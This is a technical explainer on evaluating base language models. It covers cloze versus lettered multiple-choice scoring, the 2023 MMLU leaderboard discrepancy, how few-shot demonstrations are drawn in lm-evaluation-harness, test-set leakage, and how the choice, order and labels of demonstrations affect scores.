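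OLMES therefore tests every model in both forms and reports the better result. *OPEN-1B* follows this rule for most of its benchmarks, but for MMLU it used only letters to save computation. That explains OLMo 2 1B's near-chance score of 26.9. Two older models of about the same size, TinyLlama and OLMo 1B, scored 33.6 and 33.4 on MMLU in Gu's cloze tests. A near-chance score on the letter form is thus poor evidence that a small model knows nothing about the subjects.

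The better form also depends on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral models without demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy on six of their eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
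| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Scoring answer letters worked better for exam questions, many of which ask "which of the following" and hardly make sense without the list of options. Scoring the full answer texts worked better where the task is to continue a passage, since models are pretrained to do that. With up to ten demonstrations, the gaps between the two methods shrank but often didn't disappear.

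Some of these gaps are probably larger than a normal few-shot test would show. The cloze prompt that Lee and colleagues print for MMLU is a question with no "Answer:" after it, and a base model may well continue it with something other than an answer. Stronger models with demonstrations can also do well with letters on tasks that favour cloze. Gu's team found that Llama 3 70B did better with letters on PIQA, where it scored 91.6. The Olmo 3 team uses letters for MMLU, ARC and PIQA but still ranks full texts for HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

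When options are labelled with letters, a model may also choose by position. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight small instruction-tuned models. The HaluEval benchmark always lists the correct answer first. SmolLM2 135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% with the options reversed. In cloze form it scored 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The obvious remedy is to put each option in each position once and average the results.

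But that remedy doesn't make the two forms equivalent. Abbas and colleagues also measured how storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 affects accuracy. For SmolLM2 1.7B on HaluEval, accuracy rose by 9.8 points in cloze form with the token correction and by an insignificant 0.8 without it. With letters it fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 when averaged over both orders. Someone who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that compression helps or that it hurts, depending on the scoring rule. These models are smaller than most base models in current comparisons, and larger ones should be less biased by the order of the answers.

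### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, then its top model, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences among three programs for running MMLU. The benchmark's original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Stanford's HELM had the model generate an answer and gave a point only if the model produced the right letter. The version of lm-evaluation-harness behind the leaderboard compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

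| Model | Original code: letter probabilities | HELM: generated letter | Harness: letter and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

All three programs put five demonstrations in the prompt, with only slight differences in wording. The first two give similar scores because, after five demonstrations, the most probable token is nearly always one of the answer letters. With the harness, LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower and fell behind Falcon 40B, while the two weakest models in the table went from about chance to answering a third of the questions correctly.

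The harness can disagree with the others because the length and wording of an option again influence the result. The text after the letter only repeats an option from the prompt, but the model is never quite certain to copy it, so each extra token lowers the total. A software fault may also have contributed. A user on Hugging Face's forum reported an error in how the harness tokenized answers, which put LLaMA models in particular at a disadvantage. The published scores don't show how much of the 15 points came from each cause.

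The harness developers changed their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face re-ran the leaderboard. This fixed one ranking but didn't make MMLU scores comparable in general. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still criticized developers for reporting scores from non-standard prompts.

### The Oslo study of evaluation setups

OLMES chose its rules partly by convention and partly by which ones gave higher scores, but a higher score isn't necessarily more informative. In an October 2026 study from the University of Oslo, Qian and colleagues tried to judge setups by how useful their scores are to a developer during pretraining.

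The researchers tested their 26 two-billion-parameter models at 11 points in training, which covered 100 billion tokens per model. To see whether the results held at larger scale, they also tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B. The study used 80 tasks and took about 18,000 GPU hours.

They varied eight choices:

- no demonstrations or five
- one prompt wording or several
- how to rescale tasks with different chance levels
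- whether to average over tasks or over categories of task
- cloze, multiple-choice or hybrid form
- no length correction, characters or PMI
- accuracy, answer probability, or answer probability as a share of all the options
- greedy decoding or random sampling, for written answers

This gave 1,488 combinations for multiple-choice tasks alone, although not every language had all the variants. They rated each combination on three measures. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between a model's score and the amount of text it has trained on. Non-randomness is the gap between the best final score and chance, divided by the typical fluctuation over the last five checkpoints. Ranking consistency is how closely the order of the models at one checkpoint matches their order at the next.

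Ranking consistency was measured with Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the number they place in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For the two setups that ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, tau was −0.6. Six models form 15 pairs, so without ties the setups agreed on three pairs and disagreed on twelve. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first under one setup and last under the other, while two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

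One of these setups used cloze form, accuracy and no length correction. The other used letters and answer probability with the character correction. They also rescaled and averaged the tasks differently, so we can't tell from this example which choice caused the reversal. One possible cause is the combination of letters with answer probability. A model that gives each of four letters a probability of 0.25 scores 0.25, and one that gives each letter 0.05 scores 0.05, though both are only guessing. When models are too small to use letters well, such a setup may mostly rank them by how likely they are to produce any of the four letters.

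Qian and colleagues judged each choice by comparing pairs of setups that differed only in that choice and counting how often each option did better. The table gives these win rates, averaged over the three measures.

| Option | 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze form | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice form | 20% | 38% |
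| Single prompt wording | 37% | 35% |

Some results were the same at both scales. Five demonstrations worked better than none, and several prompt wordings worked better than one, with little difference between taking their mean and taking their maximum. The character correction was usually best, though only slightly so for the small models, where its win rate was 55%.

The preferences for form and metric weakened with scale. On monotonicity, which measures how steadily scores rise during training, the lettered form had a win rate of 2% for the small models and 30% for the larger ones. Its win rate on ranking consistency rose from 33% to 71%, and accuracy's win rate on monotonicity rose from 9% to 53%. This fits what happened to OLMo on MMLU. A small model's lettered accuracy is mostly noise around 25%, and becomes informative once the model can use the format and scores well above chance.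 For Norwegian, the larger models did best in the hybrid form, which lets them compare the options without having to produce a letter.

However, the 93% figure is weaker evidence for answer probability than it seems. Pretraining directly raises the probability of ordinary text, so a score based on that probability should rise steadily almost by construction. The non-randomness criterion also favours it, because the researchers set the chance level for answer probability at 0. In the Nile example, the character-corrected answer probability is 0.88 for the right answer, 0.87 for the Congo and 0.68 for Cairo. A model that couldn't distinguish between the options would still score far above 0. Answer probability also won 92% of comparisons on ranking consistency, where neither objection applies so directly, but consistent differences between models could be differences in fluency.

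Qian and his co-authors acknowledge that a setup can do well on all three measures and still test something narrow. They also call the differences between scales suggestive, because they had only three larger models and only the Finnish and Norwegian tasks came in more than one form. Their results give a developer good reason to use cloze form and answer probability for small models early in training, but don't settle the choice between cloze and letters for a finished model of seven billion parameters or more.

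### Ranking statements instead of answers

The cloze form usually still includes a question. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) removed the question as well. They took about 89,000 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets and had a language model turn each option into a statement. The Kenya item would become "The capital of Kenya is Kampala", "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi" and so on. A model got the item right if it gave the true statement the lowest perplexity, or the highest average probability per token. The researchers also gave each model the original question with its lettered options and read the answer from its output.

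The researchers tested 95 models, base and instruction-tuned, with between 0.1 and 104 billion parameters. Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with size, within a fairly narrow range. Accuracy on the prompted questions started lower but rose steeply and ended far higher. It overtook accuracy on the statements at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models, although tuning hardly changed accuracy on the statements. In a check on 51 models, the researchers kept the question and the full list of options in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the options. Those scores rose with size much as the scores for written answers did. The difference therefore seems to depend much more on whether the prompt contains a question and a list of options than on whether the software reads probabilities or text.

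Bondielli and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement in prompted scores comes from models getting better at selecting an answer, rather than from a sharper preference for true statements. This is plausible, and it agrees with a finding by Ettinger and colleagues. Across 70 open models, they found that ranked answer texts and written answers put the models in similar orders, but lettered questions put them in a different order.

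Still, the flat curve for statements doesn't show that large models know little more than small ones. Competing statements share most of their words, so the average differences in perplexity were close to zero, and small, incidental differences in wording could decide an item. The researchers didn't correct for how common each option is, as PMI would. Their prompts for the lettered questions also appear to have had no demonstrations, which would lower the scores of small base models in particular. With five solved examples in the prompt, the crossover for base models might well occur at a smaller model size.

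## Where the examples come from and how they are drawn

Demonstrations usually come from a benchmark's training or development set, but some evaluators choose a short list by hand, and others draw from the test data. Evaluators must also decide whether every test item gets the same demonstrations. These choices determine what can change between trials and whether a prompt can reveal the answer to a test item.

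### Four kinds of pool

Evaluators usually draw examples from a benchmark's training set, as Brown and colleagues did by default for GPT-3. The training set is normally the largest labelled part of the benchmark, and none of its questions count towards the score. ARC-Challenge has 1,119 training questions, enough for about 14 trillion different sets of five.

LAMBADA and StoryCloze had no labelled training set, so Brown's team drew demonstrations from the development sets and scored the test sets. The original Winograd benchmark, which asks what a pronoun refers to, had only one set of questions, so they drew demonstrations from the same questions they were scoring.

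For OLMES, Gu and colleagues picked five training questions for each benchmark by hand, choosing good questions with a balanced mix of answers. Random draws are often unbalanced. If A, B, C and D are equally common as answers, five random questions include all four letters only 23% of the time, and in about 6% of draws one letter is the answer to at least four of the five. A hand-picked list avoids this, and other evaluators can copy it exactly. But every score depends on the same five questions, so evaluators can't measure the effect of that choice by repeating the test.

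MMLU's development set has five questions for each of its 57 subjects, or 285 in all. These questions are meant to serve as demonstrations, since the benchmark has a separate validation set for choosing settings. A 5-shot prompt uses all five questions for its subject, so the evaluator can choose only their order. This made the standard prompt easy to keep, and Gu and colleagues note that MMLU results were therefore more reproducible than those of many other benchmarks.

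However, a pool of five is too small for repeated trials with different questions. An evaluator can put the five in 120 orders, but has to take new questions from somewhere else, such as the validation set. Some evaluators sample their own demonstrations for MMLU, so a score labeled "5-shot MMLU" may not come from the standard five.

### Fixed, shared and fresh demonstrations

Evaluators commonly use one fixed set of demonstrations in every run, draw one random set per trial and use it for every item, or draw a fresh set for each item.

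| Evaluation | Usual pool | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU's standard prompt | development set | fixed: the five questions for the subject |
| OLMES | training set | fixed: five questions chosen by hand |
| HELM | training set | shared: one random set for all items, repeated with three sets |
| GPT-3 | training set | fresh for each item |
| lm-evaluation-harness, default settings | training set, if the task has one | fresh for each item |

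According to the documentation of AISBench, another evaluation program, the most common method is to use a fixed set of training questions. The evaluator lists the questions by number, and the program puts them before every test item.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) explains why HELM doesn't follow GPT-3 in drawing new examples for each item. In a trial of 200 items, with five examples each from a pool of 1,000 questions, fresh draws would use about 630 different labelled questions, while a shared draw would use five. Someone who has only five labelled examples must use them for every question, and those five may happen to work badly. Fresh draws can hide this risk, because good and bad sets partly cancel out within a run. HELM therefore uses the same examples for all items, five by default and fewer when they are long, and repeats the process three times to measure how much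 the score varies.

HELM's method is better for predicting what a user with five examples will get. Drawing fresh examples for each question is useful for comparing base models, because a single run then gives a score that depends less on one lucky or unlucky set.

HELM draws demonstrations randomly but not uniformly, because its developers wanted them to cover the possible classes. If 5% of the messages to a bank are fraud reports, five messages drawn uniformly will include no fraud report 77% of the time, and that label may not appear in the prompt at all. *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024), which tested models on business tasks, adopted HELM's sampling for this reason. But it used only one random set for each benchmark, and its researchers warn that a poor set would affect the results of all the models. Even when every model gets the same demonstrations,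 a poor set could lower some scores more than others.

Running every item with three sets also triples the computation. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) compared this with pairing items and sets at random, so that a given item might appear with only one of the three. Random pairing gave more reliable comparisons between models for the same amount of computation, and could match the original reliability with less than half as much. However, each set then covers only some of the items, which makes it harder to see how much the sets differ.

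### Split, sampler and seed in lm-evaluation-harness

In lm-evaluation-harness, a task's `fewshot_split` setting specifies which split of the benchmark supplies the demonstrations. If the task doesn't set it, the harness's `Task` class uses the training split, or the validation split if there is no training split. If neither exists, it uses the test split and logs a warning that this is "not recommended".

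The `sampler` setting controls how examples are drawn. By default, the program makes a new random draw for each item. The alternative, `first_n`, takes the first k questions in order, which suits MMLU's ready-made sets. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *TaskConfig*, the evaluator can also fix the demonstrations by hand, either by listing question numbers under `fewshot_indices` or by writing out whole examples under `samples`. But if the task also names a split, the program uses the split and ignores the written examples. Someone who adds written examples to an existing task could easily miss this, since the only sign is a warning in the log.

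A random number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of draws. According to the lm-evaluation-harness *CLI Reference*, the `--seed` option takes four numbers, and the default is `0,1234,1234,1234`. The fourth controls the choice of demonstrations, and the program saves it with the results.

With the default seed, two laboratories that run the same task will normally give each item the same demonstrations. They can then check each other's scores, and two models tested this way receive the same prompts. But the score still comes from one draw per item. Running the program ten times with the default seed gives essentially the same score each time, so averaging the runs does not reduce any error from the choice of demonstrations, and a standard deviation of zero across them would show only that the seed had fixed the draws.

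For ten real trials, the evaluator has to run the program with ten different values of the fourth number, for example `--seed 0,1234,1234,1` and then `--seed 0,1234,1234,2`. Several other settings can defeat this:

- With `first_n` or a fixed list, the seed has no effect on the demonstrations, so ten seeds give the same prompts ten times.
- The `repeats` setting sends the same prompt to the model again instead of drawing new demonstrations. It works only for generated answers, and under greedy decoding those will normally be identical.
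- With `--cache_requests true`, the program saves finished prompts and reuses them later. In the published code, the name of the saved file depends on the task, the number of demonstrations and several other settings, but not on the seed. A run with a new seed can therefore load the old prompts. Setting the option to `refresh` rebuilds them.

The last problem is the most serious because the results file would list a different seed for each run, so an evaluator could easily mistake ten identical scores for evidence that the choice of demonstrations makes no difference.

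An item's demonstrations can change even when the seed stays the same. The program draws demonstrations for each item in turn from a single random sequence, so each draw depends on how many came before it. If someone reruns only the items the model got wrong, those items will generally get different demonstrations, and some answers may change for that reason alone. Splitting the items among several processes also changes the draws, since each process starts from the same seed but handles only its own share.

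Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, avoided this problem by calculating a separate random seed for each item from the dataset's name and the item's identifier. Each item then gets the same demonstrations regardless of how many other items the evaluator runs or in what order.

### Drawing demonstrations from the test data

Some evaluators draw demonstrations from the questions they are scoring, as Brown's team did for Winograd. The developers of Foundation-Sec-8B, a base model for cybersecurity, also drew theirs from benchmark data. This can be the only option when a benchmark has a single set of questions, but a prompt can then include the question being scored along with its answer.

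The evaluator must at least exclude the current item from its own demonstrations. A simple method is to draw k + 1 items, remove the current one if it is among them, and keep the first k of the rest. Without this step, each item has a k/N chance of appearing among its own demonstrations, where N is the number of test items. With five demonstrations and 100 items, about five items per trial would have their answers in the prompt. If a model would otherwise get 60% right and always copies an answer that is in the prompt, its expected score rises to 62%. With 10,000 items, the gain is only 0.02 percentage points.

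lm-evaluation-harness excludes the test item from its own few-shot examples only when the task's settings give the few-shot split and the test split the same name. This works when the evaluator has deliberately named the test split as the pool. When the program falls back on the test split because the task names no other, the few-shot setting is empty, so the names don't match and the code as published does not exclude the item.

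The final example in *Your First Task*, the lm-evaluation-harness tutorial, sets up GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and names only the test split. If someone added demonstrations, they would come from the test problems, and some problems would appear in their own prompts. With five demonstrations, this would affect about 0.4% of the 1,319 test problems, which is too few to matter much. On a new benchmark with 100 questions and no training set, scores could rise by a couple of points.

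A shared set needs a different remedy. If all items share five demonstrations from the test data, the evaluator can't fairly score those five, and dropping them changes the scored set from trial to trial. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right whatever the demonstrations are. Its score is 55/95 (57.9%) if it gets all five dropped questions right, and 60/95 (63.2%) if it gets them all wrong. The score can vary between these extremes from trial to trial even when none of the model's answers change.

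The evaluator can keep the scored set the same across trials by setting aside part of the data, say 20 of the 100 questions, drawing every trial's examples from those, and always scoring the other 80. Alternatively, the evaluator can score all 100 by drawing new examples for each question and excluding only that question from the draw.

A September 2026 paper by Sadrieh and Štefánik gives a well-documented example of such fresh draws. They tested ways of fine-tuning base models to make them less sensitive to the wording of prompts, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 others. For comparison, they tested the original base models with four demonstrations. They drew these from the evaluation data, excluding the current item, and kept the same four when they changed the template, so a difference between two templates couldn't come from a different choice of demonstrations.

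They acknowledge that this procedure favours the few-shot base models, which saw solved examples of each test task while the fine-tuned models did not. The best fine-tuning method still did better on all four models despite this disadvantage, which strengthens the result. With Qwen3 8B, however, the base model given four demonstrations averaged 0.660 on Rouge-L, which measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the reference, against 0.634 after ordinary fine-tuning with one template per dataset. Some of that lead may come from having seen solved examples of the test tasks.

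Demonstrations from a training set would have given the base models much the same advantage, so drawing them from evaluation data probably explains little of the lead. At least some of the benchmarks also have training sets that could have been used instead, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, whose training sets Gu and colleagues used for OLMES.

Excluding the current item doesn't remove questions that are nearly the same. If the item is "What is the capital of Kenya?", the demonstration "Nairobi is the capital of which country?" gives away the answer, even though the two questions have different texts and answers. Reading tests have a similar problem when several questions are about the same passage, since one solved question can help with another.

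Winograd questions are an extreme case because they come in pairs. In a well-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, meaning the trophy, or too small, meaning the suitcase. A model shown one version with its answer could work out the other by contrast, or it could copy the answer and get it wrong, so a near-duplicate can lower a score as well as raise it. In describing their method, Brown and colleagues don't mention how they handled pairs.

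Software can catch exact repeats fairly easily. FlexEval, an evaluation program from SB Intuitions, checks whether any demonstration has the same input as the current item. Comparing inputs also catches a question that appears in both the training and test sets, which excluding an item by its number would miss. But it wouldn't catch the Nairobi question or the other half of a Winograd pair. To avoid those, the evaluator has to group related questions, by passage or by pair, and draw demonstrations only from other groups. This is also necessary with a separate training set if the benchmark's makers wrote several questions about each passage and then split the questions at random between the training and test sets.

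## How much the choice and order of examples changes the score

In 2021, two research groups found that changing the demonstrations, or just their order, could lower the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from around 90% to chance. Both groups mainly tested classification tasks with only a few labels. Newer base models usually vary much less, especially on knowledge questions such as MMLU, but a badly unbalanced set of demonstrations can still sharply lower a score.

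### Three biases in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters on SST-2, where the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten random sets of four demonstrations and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. With two demonstrations, a negative review followed by a positive one gave 88.5%, and the opposite order gave 51.3%. Adding demonstrations didn't reliably help, and accuracy still varied widely with 16.

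The researchers traced most of this to three biases, the first of which is towards labels that are frequent in the prompt. With a single demonstration, GPT-3 often repeated that demonstration's label for other items. This is why its accuracy on DBPedia, a test of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, also found that whether one demonstration beats none depends heavily on which example is used.

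GPT-3 also tended to predict labels that appeared near the end of the prompt. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by one negative review, it labelled nearly 90% of the items negative. It also tended to predict words that are common in pretraining text. On DBPedia, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the classes are equally large.

These biases explain why many bad prompts score close to 50% on SST-2. Half of its reviews are positive, so a model that gives every review the same label scores 50%, even if it consistently gives positive reviews a higher probability of being positive than negative ones. Zhao and colleagues found one prompt with which GPT-3 could tell the reviews apart but used the wrong cut-off. It would have scored 94% if it had answered "positive" only above a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5.

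### Correcting the bias with an empty item

To estimate the right cut-off without using any more labelled examples, Zhao's team replaced the item with a string that contains nothing to classify, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 0.5. After one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "positive" 0.618 and "negative" 0.382. The correction divides each label's probability for the real item by its probability for the empty one, and the label with the highest result becomes the answer:

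corrected score of label y = p(y | demonstrations, item) / p(y | demonstrations, "N/A").

Suppose the model gives an item 0.58 for positive and 0.42 for negative. Without the correction, the answer is positive. The corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer becomes negative. An item with 0.70 for positive stays positive, with corrected scores of 1.13 for positive and 0.79 for negative. With two labels, the correction moves the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.618. It is the same as the PMI correction used for cloze answers, except that the comparison prompt keeps the demonstrations, so the correction accounts for the bias they cause.

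The table gives accuracy for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with four demonstrations. Each entry gives the mean over five random sets of demonstrations, followed by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a single set's score typically lies from the mean.

| Benchmark | Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | sort news into 4 topics | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| CB | judge whether a text supports a claim (3 labels) | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
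| SST-2 | label reviews positive or negative | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| DBPedia | sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes | 84.6 ± 5.8 | 86.9 ± 4.0 |
| LAMA | complete a factual statement | 62.0 ± 2.4 | 61.8 ± 2.9 |

On AG News, the correction added 25 points and removed most of the variation, so the uncorrected score was far below what the model could do. On LAMA, which tests facts such as where someone was born, the scores varied little even without the correction, and applying it made no real difference.

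The correction assumes the model has the same bias for "N/A" as for real items, which may not be true, since "N/A" doesn't resemble a real film review. Zhao's team averaged over three empty inputs to make the estimate steadier. Results on other models are mixed. In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022), the correction raised the average four-shot accuracy of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, from 71.7% to 75.9%. But most of that gain came from one dataset, where accuracy rose from 29.1% to 64.8%, and on another it fell slightly.

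### Good orders don't transfer between models

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested whether some orders are good for every model, which would let evaluators find one and keep using it. They tested four GPT-2 and two GPT-3 models on eleven classification benchmarks. For most of the models, they ran five sets of demonstrations in 24 orders each, or 120 runs per benchmark. The largest GPT-3 was expensive to run, so they used only two sets in 12 orders.

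An order of examples that works well with one model can work badly with another. One order of four SST-2 reviews gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion one. Ranking all 24 orders by accuracy for each model gave a rank correlation of only 0.05 between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion GPT-3 models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Patterns of labels, such as positive, negative, negative, positive, didn't transfer between models either.

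The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the largest GPT-3 scored almost the same with most orders. It averaged 93.9% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or one or two of the 256 items, so the ranking of its orders was bound to be close to random. The near-ties don't affect the fall from 88.7% to 51.6%.

Using a larger model reduced the variation much more on some benchmarks than on others. On SST-2, the standard deviation was 10.7 points for the smaller GPT-3 and 0.6 for the larger. But on Subj, where the model decides whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the larger model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points.

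Lu and colleagues agree with Zhao's team about what goes wrong, since most of their failing prompts produced very unbalanced answers. Choosing example orders that made a model's answers more varied, without checking whether the answers were right, raised accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms. Correcting with an empty item also raised accuracy, but in their test on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 it left large differences between prompts. A shared prompt can therefore still favour one model over another.

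### Random labels often cost little

Although the choice of examples can change the score a lot, giving them random labels often lowers it only slightly. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct label in every example with one drawn at random. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on as many as 26 classification and multiple-choice benchmarks, with 16 examples and usually five random sets. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points, and the average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

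Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. When Min's team replaced the input texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their tests. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. When the demonstrations had only inputs or only labels, scores were about as low as with no demonstrations.

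Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly show the model which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and how the text is laid out. The model has already learned in pretraining to connect an enthusiastic review with the word "positive". This also fits their finding that scores hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found that the input text matters even when every label is right. They gave models 32 SST-2 demonstrations, after editing some of the reviews and updating the labels to match. For example, they changed "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say", and the label to negative. Across 100 random runs, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, sometimes below the score with no demonstrations. The models were instruction-tuned, so the size of the effect may differ for base models.

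### When the labels do matter

Several later papers show that Min's result is less general than it first appeared. This is partly because some of the models did little better than guessing on many of the classification benchmarks even with correct labels, as the researchers note, so wrong labels couldn't lower their accuracy much.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) analyzes 17 classification benchmarks individually as well as on average. In its setup, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.31 points for every 1% of demonstrations with a wrong label. On a task with two labels, random labels are wrong half the time, which by this estimate would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The drop ranged across tasks from slightly below zero to 0.8 points per 1% on a hate speech dataset. It was smallest on tasks that the models couldn't do even with correct labels.

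Accuracy can also stay the same when the predicted probabilities change. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over 500 random sets of demonstrations. Whenever correctly labeled demonstrations beat guessing, random labels almost always made the predictions worse. Llama 2 70B, their largest model, got worse on all nine tasks. On AG News its log-likelihood fell by 0.80, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct label by e^(−0.80), or about 0.45. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations, which may be another reason Min's team, who mostly used 16, found so little of it.

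Reversed labels are a harder test than random ones because they form a consistent pattern that a model can follow. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Google, 2023) reversed the labels in every demonstration, for example by swapping "positive" and "negative", and averaged accuracy over six datasets. The accuracy of small models barely changed. Among the PaLM base models, accuracy fell as low as 31%, well below guessing, so the model was often giving the reversed answer. The instruction-tuned versions didn't fall below guessing.

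*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random labels significantly reduce performance on almost all datasets when the demonstrations are chosen to resemble the test item. This is less of a problem for evaluators who draw demonstrations at random.

Demonstrations can even teach a model something new. Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of the paper's authors and tested whether Llama 2 models could tell who wrote each one. The messages couldn't have been in the pretraining text, yet the models did significantly better than guessing and improved with more examples.

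The evidence as a whole suggests that in an ordinary benchmark, most of the benefit of a few random demonstrations comes from their format, set of labels and topic. But correct labels can still matter, particularly for large models, so evaluators should check the pool of examples for wrong answers.

### How much newer base models vary

The most useful recent measurement is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*. They drew ten sets of demonstrations for each benchmark, ran each set in the same ten orders, and scored every run on the same 500 items. This let them separately measure the standard deviation across orders with the set fixed, and across sets with the order fixed. The table gives both in percentage points for four base models, with eight demonstrations on each benchmark.

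| Base model | AG News: order | AG News: choice | MMLU: order | MMLU: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The spread on AG News has shrunk. With eight demonstrations and no correction, Zhao's team found a standard deviation of 7.8 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 2.6 for the 175-billion-parameter one. Both seven-billion-parameter models in the table vary less than either. Some of the improvement probably comes from the test rather than the models, though, because Li's team used twice as many demonstrations as there are classes, apparently two from each, while Zhao's team didn't balance the labels.

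On MMLU, the scores of all four models, including the smallest, varied by only about one or two points. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the choice of examples mattered more than their order. For Qwen2.5 7B, the standard deviation was 2.5 points when the choice varied and 1.2 points when the order varied. A worked solution shows how to lay out the reasoning, so it makes sense that some solutions help more than others wherever they appear in the prompt.

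Even these small figures probably overstate how much a full MMLU score depends on the demonstrations. A standard deviation of one point on 500 items is only five answers. If the model were equally likely to get 10% of the items right or wrong with each new prompt, independently of each other, that alone would give a standard deviation of 0.7 points on 500 items, but only 0.13 on MMLU's 14,042.

The same effect weakens Li's main conclusion, that order matters nearly as much as choice. Averaged over all the models and benchmarks tested, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for order and 2.3 for choice. But any change to a prompt can flip the results on borderline items, and if those items cause most of the variation, changing the order and changing the examples will give similar standard deviations. In *D.Va* (2025), which proposes a method for selecting examples, order made very little difference.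 Three ways of ordering the selected examples gave Llama 3.2 1B scores between 68.7 and 69.3.

Two results in Li's tests are exceptions to the general improvement. Gemma 3 27B varied by 5.3 points with order and 9.3 with choice on MMLU, though by less than one point on AG News. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct varied by 8.8 points with order and 13.2 with choice on DBPedia, where it averaged 33% but reached 64% with its best order. Neither result is typical of these models on other tasks, so I would suspect a problem with the answer format before concluding that the models are unusually sensitive to examples. An evaluator who ran only one trial would not have seen this variation.

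### Why balanced answer letters help

Classification tasks with few labels are especially likely to get an unlucky draw of examples. If two labels are equally common in the pool, four random demonstrations contain two of each only 37.5% of the time, and all four have the same label 12.5% of the time. With five multiple-choice questions and four equally common answer letters, the chance that all five have the same correct letter is 1 in 256.

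Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models from the Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen families eight short descriptions, all labelled "cat", and then had them label a description of a dog. None scored above 12%, and Qwen3 8B scored 0%. Qwen3 8B reached 42% with seven "cat" examples and one "dog", and 86% with balanced labels. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave the word "dog" a probability below 0.2%, so they were largely choosing among the words that had appeared as labels.

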